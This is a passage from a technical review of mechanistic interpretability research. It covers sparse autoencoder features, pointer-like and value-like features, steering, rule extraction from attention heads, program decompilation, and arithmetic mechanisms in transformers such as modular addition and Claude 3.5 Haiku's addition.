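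This is composition across layers, from features that recognise a finished example to features that prepare the next one. The executor features mark what kind of answer should come next, but they don't show how the model finds the opposite of "hot". The work is also spread across many features. Disrupting it took the removal of several hundred, while removing a few dozen can be enough to damage the behaviours that Marks and colleagues studied.

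### What a feature responds to and what it changes

The antonym executor is easy to misread from its examples, because the word "and" has nothing to do with opposites. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) introduces a way to measure the difference between input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text so far, and output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes next.

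Both of their scores use the 20 tokens that a feature's direction favours most when converted directly into logits. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens on this list. For the output score, the researchers strengthen the feature while the model processes the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure how likely the highest-ranked token on the list becomes.

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Strengthening it had no useful effect until the model broke down and repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it moderately produced fluent text about a girl's hair. Few features score high on both measures. Input features dominate the first half of the model and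 output features the last third, while features in the layers between tend to score low on both.

A pointer-like feature should also score low on both, because each score depends on the feature having a fixed set of tokens. A feature that supports copying would respond to and promote different words in every text. The low scores in the middle layers are therefore consistent with many features there supporting operations, but features with no clear role would also score low.

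*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports that removing features with a coherent meaning typically changed the logit of the token they favour most by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for comparable features without such a meaning. Cho and colleagues removed features that fire on a single vocabulary item and found that the item's logit fell in 178 of the 208 layer conditions they tested. With one family of SAEs, however, the token nearly always returned to within a factor of two of its original rank, so other parts of the model must have carried much the same information.

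### Five tasks, from copying to recall

Hoang and colleagues studied the activations after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 features each. Their tasks ranged from pure copying to pure recall.

| Task | What the model has to do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier run of random words and give the word that followed it | Pointer-like |
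| Word Content | Find trigger words among distractors and give the label the prompt assigned to them | Pointer-like |
| PrOntoQA | Complete a rule about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin" | Pointer-like |
| Token Translation | Translate a word after several examples | Mixed |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Value-like |

The copying task is very close to the rule "repeat what followed this word last time". Since the words are random, knowledge of the world doesn't help. Translation needs both the pattern in the prompt and a memorised vocabulary.

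For each of the first four tasks, the researchers made 1,000 prompt families with 50 queries each. Prompts in a family share the same template, examples or mapping and differ only in the query. The researchers used only examples that the model answered correctly with a single token. They then selected features by their activity at the last token before the answer. A feature had to be active on 90% or more of the examples overall. It also had to be consistent within families: in no fewer than nine families out of ten, it had to be active for 90% or more of the family's queries. A feature for "apple" would fail because most prompts don't involve apples. They selected between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and SAE.

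Value-like features came from a different procedure, in which training determined which features to copy in the edit that makes the model place Paris in Japan. Korznikov and colleagues also used this edit. The procedure selected 12,900 features from the ReLU dictionary, 2,828 from the TopK dictionary and 3,654 from the Matryoshka dictionary. The 12,900 ReLU features are about a fifth of that dictionary, so many of them probably have no special connection with countries.

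None of the features selected for the first four tasks were value-like, and several were selected for more than one task. In the TopK dictionary, for example, four of the five features selected for copying were also selected for Word Content. The ReLU dictionary had much less overlap between tasks.

### Removing the pointer-like features

To check that the selected features contribute to the answer, Hoang and colleagues removed all of those for a task at once, at the last token, and measured accuracy. They added the SAE's original reconstruction error back in, so that it couldn't cause the drop. For comparison, they made 20 random selections of the same number of features, matched for how often and how strongly they fire. The unedited model's accuracy is 100% by construction. These are the results for the TopK SAE:

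| Task | Features removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Word Content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| PrOntoQA | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Token Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Removing nine of the 65,000 features is enough to ruin performance on Word Content. The selected features did more damage than the matched ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. The effect was largest for the Matryoshka SAE on PrOntoQA, where removing 20 features left 17.9%, and smallest for the ReLU SAE on copying, where removing five left 95.7%. The matching can only be approximate because the rule had already selected every feature that met its thresholds, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on Word Content.

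The experiment does not show how much each of the nine features contributes. One might account for nearly all of the effect, each might contribute a part, or several might carry the same information. Removing them one at a time wouldn't settle the question either, because this method understates the role of features that carry the same information, as *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out.

### Copying "apple" and copying "car"

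Hoang and colleagues next asked whether removing a given feature has the same effect every time. They ran the model twice in each context, once with the full SAE reconstruction and once with the feature taken out, and subtracted the logits:

Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

Δ has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. At layer 12, removing a feature always subtracts the same direction, and only the amount varies. Any difference in the direction of Δ must therefore come from the later layers, which process the change together with everything else in the prompt.

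To compare contexts, the researchers scaled each Δ to length 1 and averaged the dot products of all pairs. An average close to 1 means the feature has one consistent effect, and they set the threshold at 0.8. For averages below that, they checked whether the effects lay along one line but in opposite directions, formed several tight clusters, or shared a space of at most eight dimensions. They called an effect diffuse if it was spread over many dimensions, and undefined if it met none of their criteria.

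Suppose a feature supports copying, and removing it lowers the logit of the word to be copied by 1 and changes nothing else. When the right answer is "apple", the logit change Δ has −1 in the entry for "apple" and zeros elsewhere. When the answer is "car", the −1 is in the entry for "car", so the dot product of the two Δ vectors is 0. With 50 different words to copy, the effects would point in 50 directions at right angles to each other, although the feature does the same job each time. If removing a feature always lowered the logit of "France" by 1 and changed nothing else, the dot product of any two Δ vectors would be 1.

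The table adds up the results for the three SAEs. It counts a pointer-like feature once for each task it was selected for and leaves out 8,750 value-like features with too few usable contexts.

| Effect of removing the feature | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 159 (67%) | 5,960 (56%) |
| Diffuse | 74 (31%) | 2,589 (24%) |
| Confined to a few dimensions | 3 (1%) | 2,032 (19%) |
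| One consistent direction | 3 (1%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| Other patterns | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Removing a feature of either kind very rarely changes the output in a single consistent direction, even when the feature is connected with a fact. For example, removing a feature for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in the next. The two kinds differ mainly in how often the effects stay within a few dimensions.

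The different selection procedures could explain part of this gap. A pointer-like feature has to be active on at least 90% of examples, which have many different answers. A value-like feature may be active for only a handful of cities. If those cities are all in Japan, its effects will tend to be similar whether or not it is a different kind of feature. A fairer comparison would match the features on how many different answers they cover.

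Diffuse effects are also ambiguous. They could come from removing the perfect copying feature, or from removing a feature whose absence disturbs the model in a different, useless way each time. Measuring what happens to the right answer in each context could distinguish the two cases. If removing a feature makes "apple" less likely when the rule requires "apple", and "car" less likely when it requires "car", its effects are consistent with the rule even though they share no direction.

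### Consequences for steering

Steering usually adds the same direction in every prompt. Hoang and colleagues suggest that this may not be enough to control operations such as copying, and that interventions may have to adapt to the prompt. They are right if the goal is a particular output, because strengthening a copying feature doesn't determine which word the model copies. But function vectors show that a fixed vector can trigger an operation whose output varies. The antonym vector works even though it would look diffuse in an analysis of logits, since it promotes a different word for each query. A diffuse effect on the logits is therefore a poor reason to give up on steering with a feature.

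A good label is also a poor reason to choose a feature for steering. Arad and colleagues tested their output score on AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. Dropping features with low output scores raised the benchmark score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the benchmark's original figures for SAEs. Relative to their own unfiltered features, the score rose by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07 at both layers.

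This filter could discard the features one wants for operations such as copying or translation, because it measures whether a feature promotes a fixed list of tokens after "In my experience,", a prompt with nothing to copy or translate.

Other recent work tries to use the dictionary to predict what steering will do. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that one can partly predict how strongly one has to steer with a feature from how closely other features' directions surround it. This relationship held for two Gemma 2 models and more weakly for Llama 3.1 8B, but it faded in deep layers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it.

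### Are these features parts of rules?

Hoang and colleagues' features do best on the first of the three tests for a rule, which requires the same part to serve different contents. They selected only features that were active across hundreds of random words, and some of these features recur in several tasks. But the features might be active because of something else that the prompts share.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined features of Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some track how far a token is from the start of the text, so they could easily be active on nearly every prompt of a similar length. Others seem to represent the topic of the current text. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with the pair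 pulled the model's writing towards the topics of the current text. A language model judging the results against examples from the same text found 4% of them unclear, compared with 71% when the examples came from other texts. These features resemble pointers because their content depends on the context, but tracking a topic is not a rule. Hoang and colleagues used different SAEs, so their features may not be the same.

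Prompt format is a more serious worry. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same task from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and found them nearly at right angles. Todd and colleagues had tried 20 templates, but varied only the introductory words and separators. In one test, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, with "salty" as the query. The table shows which token gained most when they added an antonym vector. A concept vector is built like a function vector, but from heads whose outputs are similar for the same task, whatever the format.

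| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English prompts | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French prompts | "su", start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice prompts | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector carried "antonym, in French" or "antonym, in multiple choice". The concept vector was much closer to "antonym" alone, but it did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the task. The two kinds of vector also come from different heads, with no overlap between the five highest-scoring heads of each kind in any of the four models. So the parts that represent a relation most abstractly may not be the ones that make the model apply it, and a search for features with strong causal effects could well find format-specific ones. Giving the model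 the same copying or labelling task in several formats would show whether the same pointer-like features remain necessary. The executors in Gemma 1 are somewhat less tied to format, since the antonym executor also fires in ordinary prose.

The second test requires that changing the part changes behaviour as the rule predicts. The comparison with matched features shows that removing just any equally active features would not do the same damage. But a drop in accuracy on one task doesn't show whether the model could still recall facts or write grammatical English. Kharlapenko and colleagues have better evidence that the damage is specific. When they removed the most important features for one task, the damage was mostly limited to that task and closely related ones, such as other translation tasks. Neither study reports whether features from the kind of random dictionary that did surprisingly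 well at editing facts would have similar effects.

Within a format, function vectors pass the third test, generalisation to new cases. They work on new words and in sentences unlike the original prompts. For the pointer-like features, a strong version of this test would be to select them for their role in copying, remove them during a new task that also requires copying, and predict in advance which answers will fail.

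The evidence for pointer-like features also comes from one small model, one layer and the last token. The last token is a sensible place to look for a representation of the task, because *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors form mainly at the colon just before an answer. But the detectors fire on earlier answers, so the last token is the wrong place to look for them. Removing features at the last token may also stop attention from finding the word to copy, but this can't show how attention finds that word.

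## Extracting rules from attention heads

To repeat what followed a word last time, a model has to find the word's earlier occurrence, which it does through attention. Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can show that a head retrieved "Sally" but not why it attended there. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by using the weights of attention heads to write explicit rules for when features of the heads' output fire. It is the most direct attempt so far to state rules in terms of SAE features.

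### Attention scores as feature interactions

For the current token t, a head computes a score for each token i up to that point:

score(t, i) = Qxₜ · Kxᵢ

Here xₜ and xᵢ are the two tokens' activations, and the matrices Q and K turn them into a query and a key. Replacing each activation with its sum of SAE features and multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

score(t, i) = Σⱼ Σₖ fⱼ(t) × fₖ(i) × (Qdⱼ · Kdₖ)

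The strengths fⱼ(t) and fₖ(i) depend on the text, but Qdⱼ · Kdₖ depends only on the weights. Friedman and colleagues call it the attention score of query feature j and key feature k. If this score is 0.5 for "speaks" and "Canadian city", and the two features have strengths of 2 and 3, the pair adds 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 to the score between the tokens.

To get the attention weights aₜᵢ, the head raises e to the power of each token's score and divides by the total. The researchers trained another SAE on the head's output, which mixes the tokens' values in these proportions. The input to one of this SAE's features also splits into terms:

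input = Σᵢ Σₖ aₜᵢ × fₖ(i) × (Vdₖ · u)

The value score of feature k is Vdₖ · u, where V is the matrix that computes values and u is the output feature's encoder direction. If the score is positive, attending to a token with feature k promotes the output feature. Both formulas leave out whatever the first SAE failed to reconstruct.

### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

A key feature gives a skip-gram rule when it has a high value score and a high attention score with some query feature. In Friedman and colleagues' illustration, the rule "[Canadian city] ... speaks" promotes "English" when the current word is "speaks" and a Canadian city occurs anywhere earlier in the text.

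Absence rules arise because attention weights always sum to one, so a token that gains attention takes it from the others. Suppose the text mentions Toronto, and "speaks" has a score of 2 with it. If the text also mentions Montreal, where most people speak French, a head could avoid predicting "English" by giving Montreal a higher score and a slightly negative value. In this example with invented numbers, "the" stands for the rest of the text:

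| Token | Score | Value | Weight without Montreal | Weight with Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| "Toronto" | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| "Montreal" | 3 | −0.2 | | 0.71 |
| Input to "English" | | | 0.88 | 0.12 |

If the "English" feature needs an input of 0.5 to fire, Montreal switches it off. Most of the drop in input comes from the attention Montreal draws away, since the input would fall to 0.26 even if Montreal's value were zero. Friedman and colleagues call a feature that works this way a distractor.

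Counting rules arise when a head spreads its attention over several tokens. Suppose the first token of a text has a score of 2 and a value of 0, and each occurrence of "games" has a score of 0 and a value of 1. With n occurrences, the head's input to an output feature is n/(n + 7.4), which is 0.12 for one, 0.29 for three and 0.35 for four. If the feature had a threshold of 0.3, it would fire only after "games" had occurred four times. A head can also compare two counts. If it attends equally to all brackets, and opening brackets have a value of 1 and closing brackets a value of −1, the input is positive only when there are more opening brackets than closing ones.

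### Testing the rules on GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. For the inputs, they used existing residual-stream SAEs with 24,576 features each, which allow about 600 million pairs of query and key features. For a given output feature, they kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by using gradients to estimate how much each pair affected the output feature on some training text.

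They sampled 100 output features per head and used the rules to predict whether each feature would fire. They predicted that it would if, for any pair on the list, the query feature was active at the current token, the key feature was active at that token or an earlier one, and both scores were positive. Half the test passages were among those where the feature fired most strongly, and the other half were random passages where it didn't fire.

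The researchers measured precision, the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall, the share of real firings that the rules predicted. Longer lists of rules gave better approximations. Ranking pairs by slopes gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the predictions for them were still worse.

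Some features need far fewer than 100. One first-layer feature fires on "then" after an earlier "If", and this single pattern explains most of its behaviour. The next key on its list is "Both", which has its highest attention scores with the word fragment "én" and two positions in the text. These pairs look like accidental overlaps between directions. Another first-layer feature fires in passages about cars, and its list links "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" to later words such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat".

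The test overstates how precise the rules would be on ordinary text. Suppose a list matches 90% of the tokens on which a feature fires and 5% of the others. With equal numbers of each, 95% of the predicted firings are real. But many features fire on 1% of tokens or fewer, and at 1% only 15% of the predicted firings would be real. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that random passages rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature, so the test seldom catches a rule that is too broad. The predictions also ignore competition for attention, so they can't capture absence or counting rules.

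### How common are absence rules?

To find absence rules, the researchers took the strongest skip-gram pair for each output feature and looked for a distractor, a key feature with a higher attention score for the same query and a negative value score. The paper gives the frequency in three ways:

| Part of the paper | Frequency | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Over a fourth | Features with absence rules in the first layer |
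| Introduction | Over a third | Skip-gram features with at least one distractor, in a sentence about the first layer |
| Results | A majority | Skip-gram features with a distractor, with no layer specified |

The appendix reports that the share grows with depth, so a majority over all layers is compatible with a smaller share in the first layer. "Over a fourth" and "over a third" are both minimums, so they don't strictly conflict, but the paper doesn't explain why they differ.

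All of these figures count distractors in the weights, whether or not they matter in real text. A dictionary of 24,576 features gives many chances for at least one to meet both conditions, and the value score may be barely below zero. Between 5% and 25% of the passages that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor. The output feature was weaker on average in those passages, as predicted.

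Friedman and colleagues also tested the effect directly in the first layer. They found the token that most activated each distractor and inserted one to four copies of it at the start of passages that contained the skip-gram pattern. On average, the output feature became weaker with each added copy. This is good evidence that distractors can suppress features. But any extra token takes some attention from the others, so measuring how much of the drop is specific to the distractor would require comparing it with the drop from inserting a neutral word.

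A feature for the ends of web addresses shows how an incomplete rule can mislead. The feature fires on "com" after "://", a pair with an attention score of 0.079. But "com" has a higher attention score with "twitter" (0.097), which has a value score of −0.007, so in a twitter.com address the head attends to "twitter" and the feature stays off. The feature's strongest examples would suggest a rule about web addresses that leaves out this exception.

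Friedman and colleagues compare this to feature splitting. It also resembles absorption, but part of the exception comes from the model, because the head's weights draw attention to "twitter". The SAE may still have contributed by learning a separate output feature for Twitter addresses. If so, the model's later layers might treat all web addresses alike.

The evidence for counting rules consists of a few examples. In one, a first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" has occurred several times. Friedman and colleagues don't estimate how many features follow counting rules, and a tendency to fire more strongly is weaker evidence than a clear threshold would be.

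### Explaining attention on one prompt

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published a few months earlier, splits scores into the same pairs of query and key features, but for one prompt at a time and mainly in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These QK attributions also include terms for bias and reconstruction error, so they add up to the head's real score. The method then measures how much each head contributes to each link in an attribution graph. For this step, it uses residual-stream SAEs at every layer instead of cross-layer transcoders, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers a link crosses.

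The researchers used this method to explain how Haiku repeats "Aunt Sally". At the first "Sally", some heads match features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt", and mark "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it has features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the most important heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

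The researchers had to intervene on about 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate for the intervention.

This mechanism is less general than the rule it carries out. A feature for aunts and uncles doesn't help the heads repeat "Tamsin Okafor", so they would need other features for that name. With "Aunt Mary Sue", Haiku also matched "Mary" with "the token after 'Mary'", which is a more general kind of match. The two kinds of match contributed separately to the score.

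Individual prompts can also suggest a rule that is too broad. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied a head in Haiku that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". QK attributions on several examples suggested that it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The head also linked parts of long words and compared line breaks, so explaining only how it handles years leaves out most of what it does.

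QK attributions explain the score of each token separately. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it ignored others, and they have no automatic way to find the important cases. Friedman and colleagues' search for distractors addresses this problem, although it finds only potential distractors.

### A rule or a table of cases?

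A list of 100 patterns can predict a feature well without being a rule. The car feature's list looks like a table of cases. If it has entries for "vehicle" and "truck" but none that cover "van", it makes no prediction about vans. Friedman and colleagues tested their lists on new passages, but the new passages could contain the same words as those used to rank the patterns. A stricter test would leave out some cities or vehicles while extracting the rules, then check whether the rules still apply to them.

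But a long list of feature pairs can also hide a simple rule. Suppose a head attends to any token that matches the current one. Its list has one entry for "apple" with "apple", another for "car" with "car", and so on for tens of thousands of tokens. The top 100 entries would look unrelated, but in the full table, scores are high where the two features are the same and low everywhere else. The rule "attend to a matching token" describes the whole table, including tokens missing from the top 100.

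In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) look for such short descriptions automatically. They translate a small transformer into a program, remove the lines that make little difference, and try to replace each table of weights with a simple operation such as "the key equals the query". They count the program as successful if it matches the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

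One of the models had learned to copy a string in which no token occurs twice. The extracted program records which token precedes each position, finds the position whose preceding token matches the current token, and outputs the token there. The rule is to repeat what followed the current token last time, and it needs no separate entry for each token.

The method worked best on models that could handle inputs longer than those in their training data. Training used inputs of up to about 50 tokens, and the tests used up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, some models handled the longer inputs, and the researchers could extract short programs from these models but not from those that failed. For artificial languages, extraction succeeded for only 9 of the 14 languages on which models handled longer inputs, and for none of the other three.

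This fits the idea that a model that generalises has a rule, while a model that fails to generalise has something closer to a table. A failed extraction is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the method can also fail when a model's rescaling steps or MLPs don't meet its assumptions. The models were small and each trained on one task, so the results don't show how often a language model uses such programs.

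There is some evidence that attention heads in language models can match features by a general rule. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Haiku that help to check whether a statement is correct. When a prompt asks whether bananas are yellow, one group of heads responds to the match between "banana" and "yellow". When it asks whether they are red, another group responds to the mismatch. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The combined query and key weights of the first group tend to give matching features positive scores, while those of the second tend to give them negative scores. This regularity would not be necessary if the heads only stored a list of separate cases.

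Luger and colleagues found another regularity in a head that seems to attend to the odd one out in a list. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's weights help to explain this. Directions for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but the head's query for the country and its keys for those cities have a similarity of −0.47. The similarity between the query and the keys for cities in other countries is close to zero. This is like an absence rule that covers many countries at once, though it explains only part of what the head does in ordinary text.

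It can be hard to tell whether a head follows one rule or several. One head in Haiku selects the right option in multiple-choice questions, and it plays a similar role when the model classifies sentiment or follows a dialogue. These tasks use separate sets of features, which suggests separate rules. But the features that mark relevant content in each task produce similar keys through the head's key weights, even though they are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test on every example.

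A match between a query and a key can also depend on a token's place in a list. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that put nine items in different boxes and asked where one was. They compared queries and keys that matched in one chosen respect with those that did not, without using an SAE. They found two or three directions for the item's place in the list, and nine or ten for the item itself. Swapping both parts between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention to the wrong box.

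Swapping only the part for list order moved some of the attention, even for questions about items the researchers had not asked about when finding these directions. We would expect this from a rule such as "look in the second box if the item came second". But the method requires researchers to choose the property in advance, and it leaves part of the scores unexplained.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead asked a language model to write a Python program for each head's attention pattern. Each program takes a sentence and returns attention weights, so it applies to any text. They then chose the best program for each head from the whole collection. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program had been written for a different head.

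In GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama 3B, replacing the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Programs for the wrong type of head did far more damage. But many of the best-fitting programs mostly attend to the first token, and in TinyLlama, switching off the first quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them. The programs may do well on those heads only because the heads have little effect on the model's predictions.

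### Rules across several layers

Friedman and colleagues choose key features by their value scores, then look for queries that attend to the same features. This works for "If ... then", but it would probably miss the rule for repeating names. When Haiku repeats "Sally", the feature that attracts attention marks the word as an aunt's name or as the token after "Aunt", while the feature that promotes the answer is "Sally". A search that starts from "Sally" would find the query for the word after "Aunt" only by chance. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of an output feature for "the previous token is an adjective", where attention depends on position but the value depends on meaning.

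Later layers are a further problem because each of their input features needs its own rules. The first layer's input features correspond to tokens, so its rules are patterns of words. If a later-layer rule links a key feature to a query feature, and each takes 100 patterns to describe, the rule expands into 10,000 combinations. A list of 100 such rules expands into a million. Friedman and colleagues suggest that ignoring the MLPs could give approximate rules for later layers, but the descriptions would be incomplete.

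Huang and colleagues faced the same growth in program size. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the full program for a one-layer model had 56 lines, while the one for a four-layer model had 16,201,616. After pruning, both had three lines. Their method replaces MLPs with simple operations where possible, such as keeping only the largest entry in a list. Where this fails, researchers inspect how the MLP's outputs depend on its inputs. An extracted program for sorting numbers still contained such an MLP, which picked out the next number from a blurred mixture of larger ones, or ended the list when no larger number remained.

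In a language model, an earlier head may also change the information that a later head reads from a token. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues saw the odd-one-out head attend from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. To explain this link, a rule would have to be stated in features rather than words and include the earlier head.

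*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* used the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to measure how strongly each feature affects the next layer's queries and keys. It suggests that features that guide attention are most common in the middle of a model. Some of these features have no clear connection with any input or output token. One feature may also be spread across several heads. To handle this, Anthropic researchers described multitoken transcoders in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Each feature in a multitoken transcoder has its own mixture of a layer's attention patterns, so a rule for it would need to combine the scores of several heads, each with its own distractors.

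## Tasks with a known rule: arithmetic, counting and games

Researchers know the rule in arithmetic and some games before they start, whereas in ordinary text they usually have to guess which rule a model might be following. They can therefore calculate the right answer for any input and work out what each part of the model should do if it follows the rule. They still have to find out how the model gets its answers, because different methods can give the same result, as when a memorised table, an abacus and a calculator all give 95 for 36 + 59.

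### Adding by rotation

In modular addition, we add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, because dividing 14 by 12 leaves 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with 113 as the divisor, then worked out from its weights how it added.

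Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got those right and the others wrong, so at that stage it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

The finished network turns each number into an angle. The starting vector for a number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The attention and MLP layers then combine the angles for a and b:

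cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A matching formula gives the sine. The remainder needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the start. Finally, each possible answer c gets a logit made up of terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c))

This term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single value of k would make the right answer hard to pick out. When k is 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. But the network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and at the other four, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right one totals 5.

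A sum of these five terms explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network developed this general rotation mechanism before its test accuracy jumped. The jump came only as training removed the memorised answers.

This network passes all three tests for a rule. The same weights handle every pair, removing the mechanism destroys the ability, and the mechanism works on thousands of pairs that were not in the training data. In Cummins's terms, though, the network executes the rule without representing it, because the activations contain only angles and the step that adds them is in the weights.

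Changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different mechanism for modular addition, according to work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). A simple procedure can also look complicated if researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to need every frequency, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them in terms of powers. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so we can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents. The result, 3⁵, leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, as does 12. Described this way, the networks were doing addition. An SAE's dictionary is also a choice of terms, so a rule that looks like a jumble of features may be simple when described differently.

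### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models learn arithmetic from text, along with other skills. Ameisen and colleagues used attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They also gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which features were active at the equals sign. This gave them a complete record of when each feature fires on this narrow task, which they couldn't have got from only the examples that activate it most strongly.

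Haiku works on the size of the answer and its last digit in parallel:

| Step | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | About 36 and about 60 | Ends in 6 and ends in 9 |
| Combine them | "Near 36 plus near 60" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Describe the sum | About 92 | Ends in 5 |

Haiku then combines the two paths. The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. Haiku doesn't need the school method of carrying the 1, because the estimate of size is enough to choose between 85 and 95. The estimate only has to be within about 5 of the right answer. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.

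Suppressing features confirmed that the paths are largely separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" feature, the last-digit path weakened but the estimate of about 92 stayed mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, which has the last digit we would expect if it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 should give an answer ending in 2. The graph therefore identifies the paths correctly but isn't precise enough to predict every wrong answer.

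The features that combine two digits work like entries in an addition table. The model needs them first because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one contribution from each number. Suppose a feature fires when this input is above zero, and that it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two inputs together contain the same four contributions as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the latter must also be above zero, and the feature would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6.

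Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the feature helped Haiku predict a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, Haiku predicted 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6, lasted about 39 minutes and ended at minute 45.

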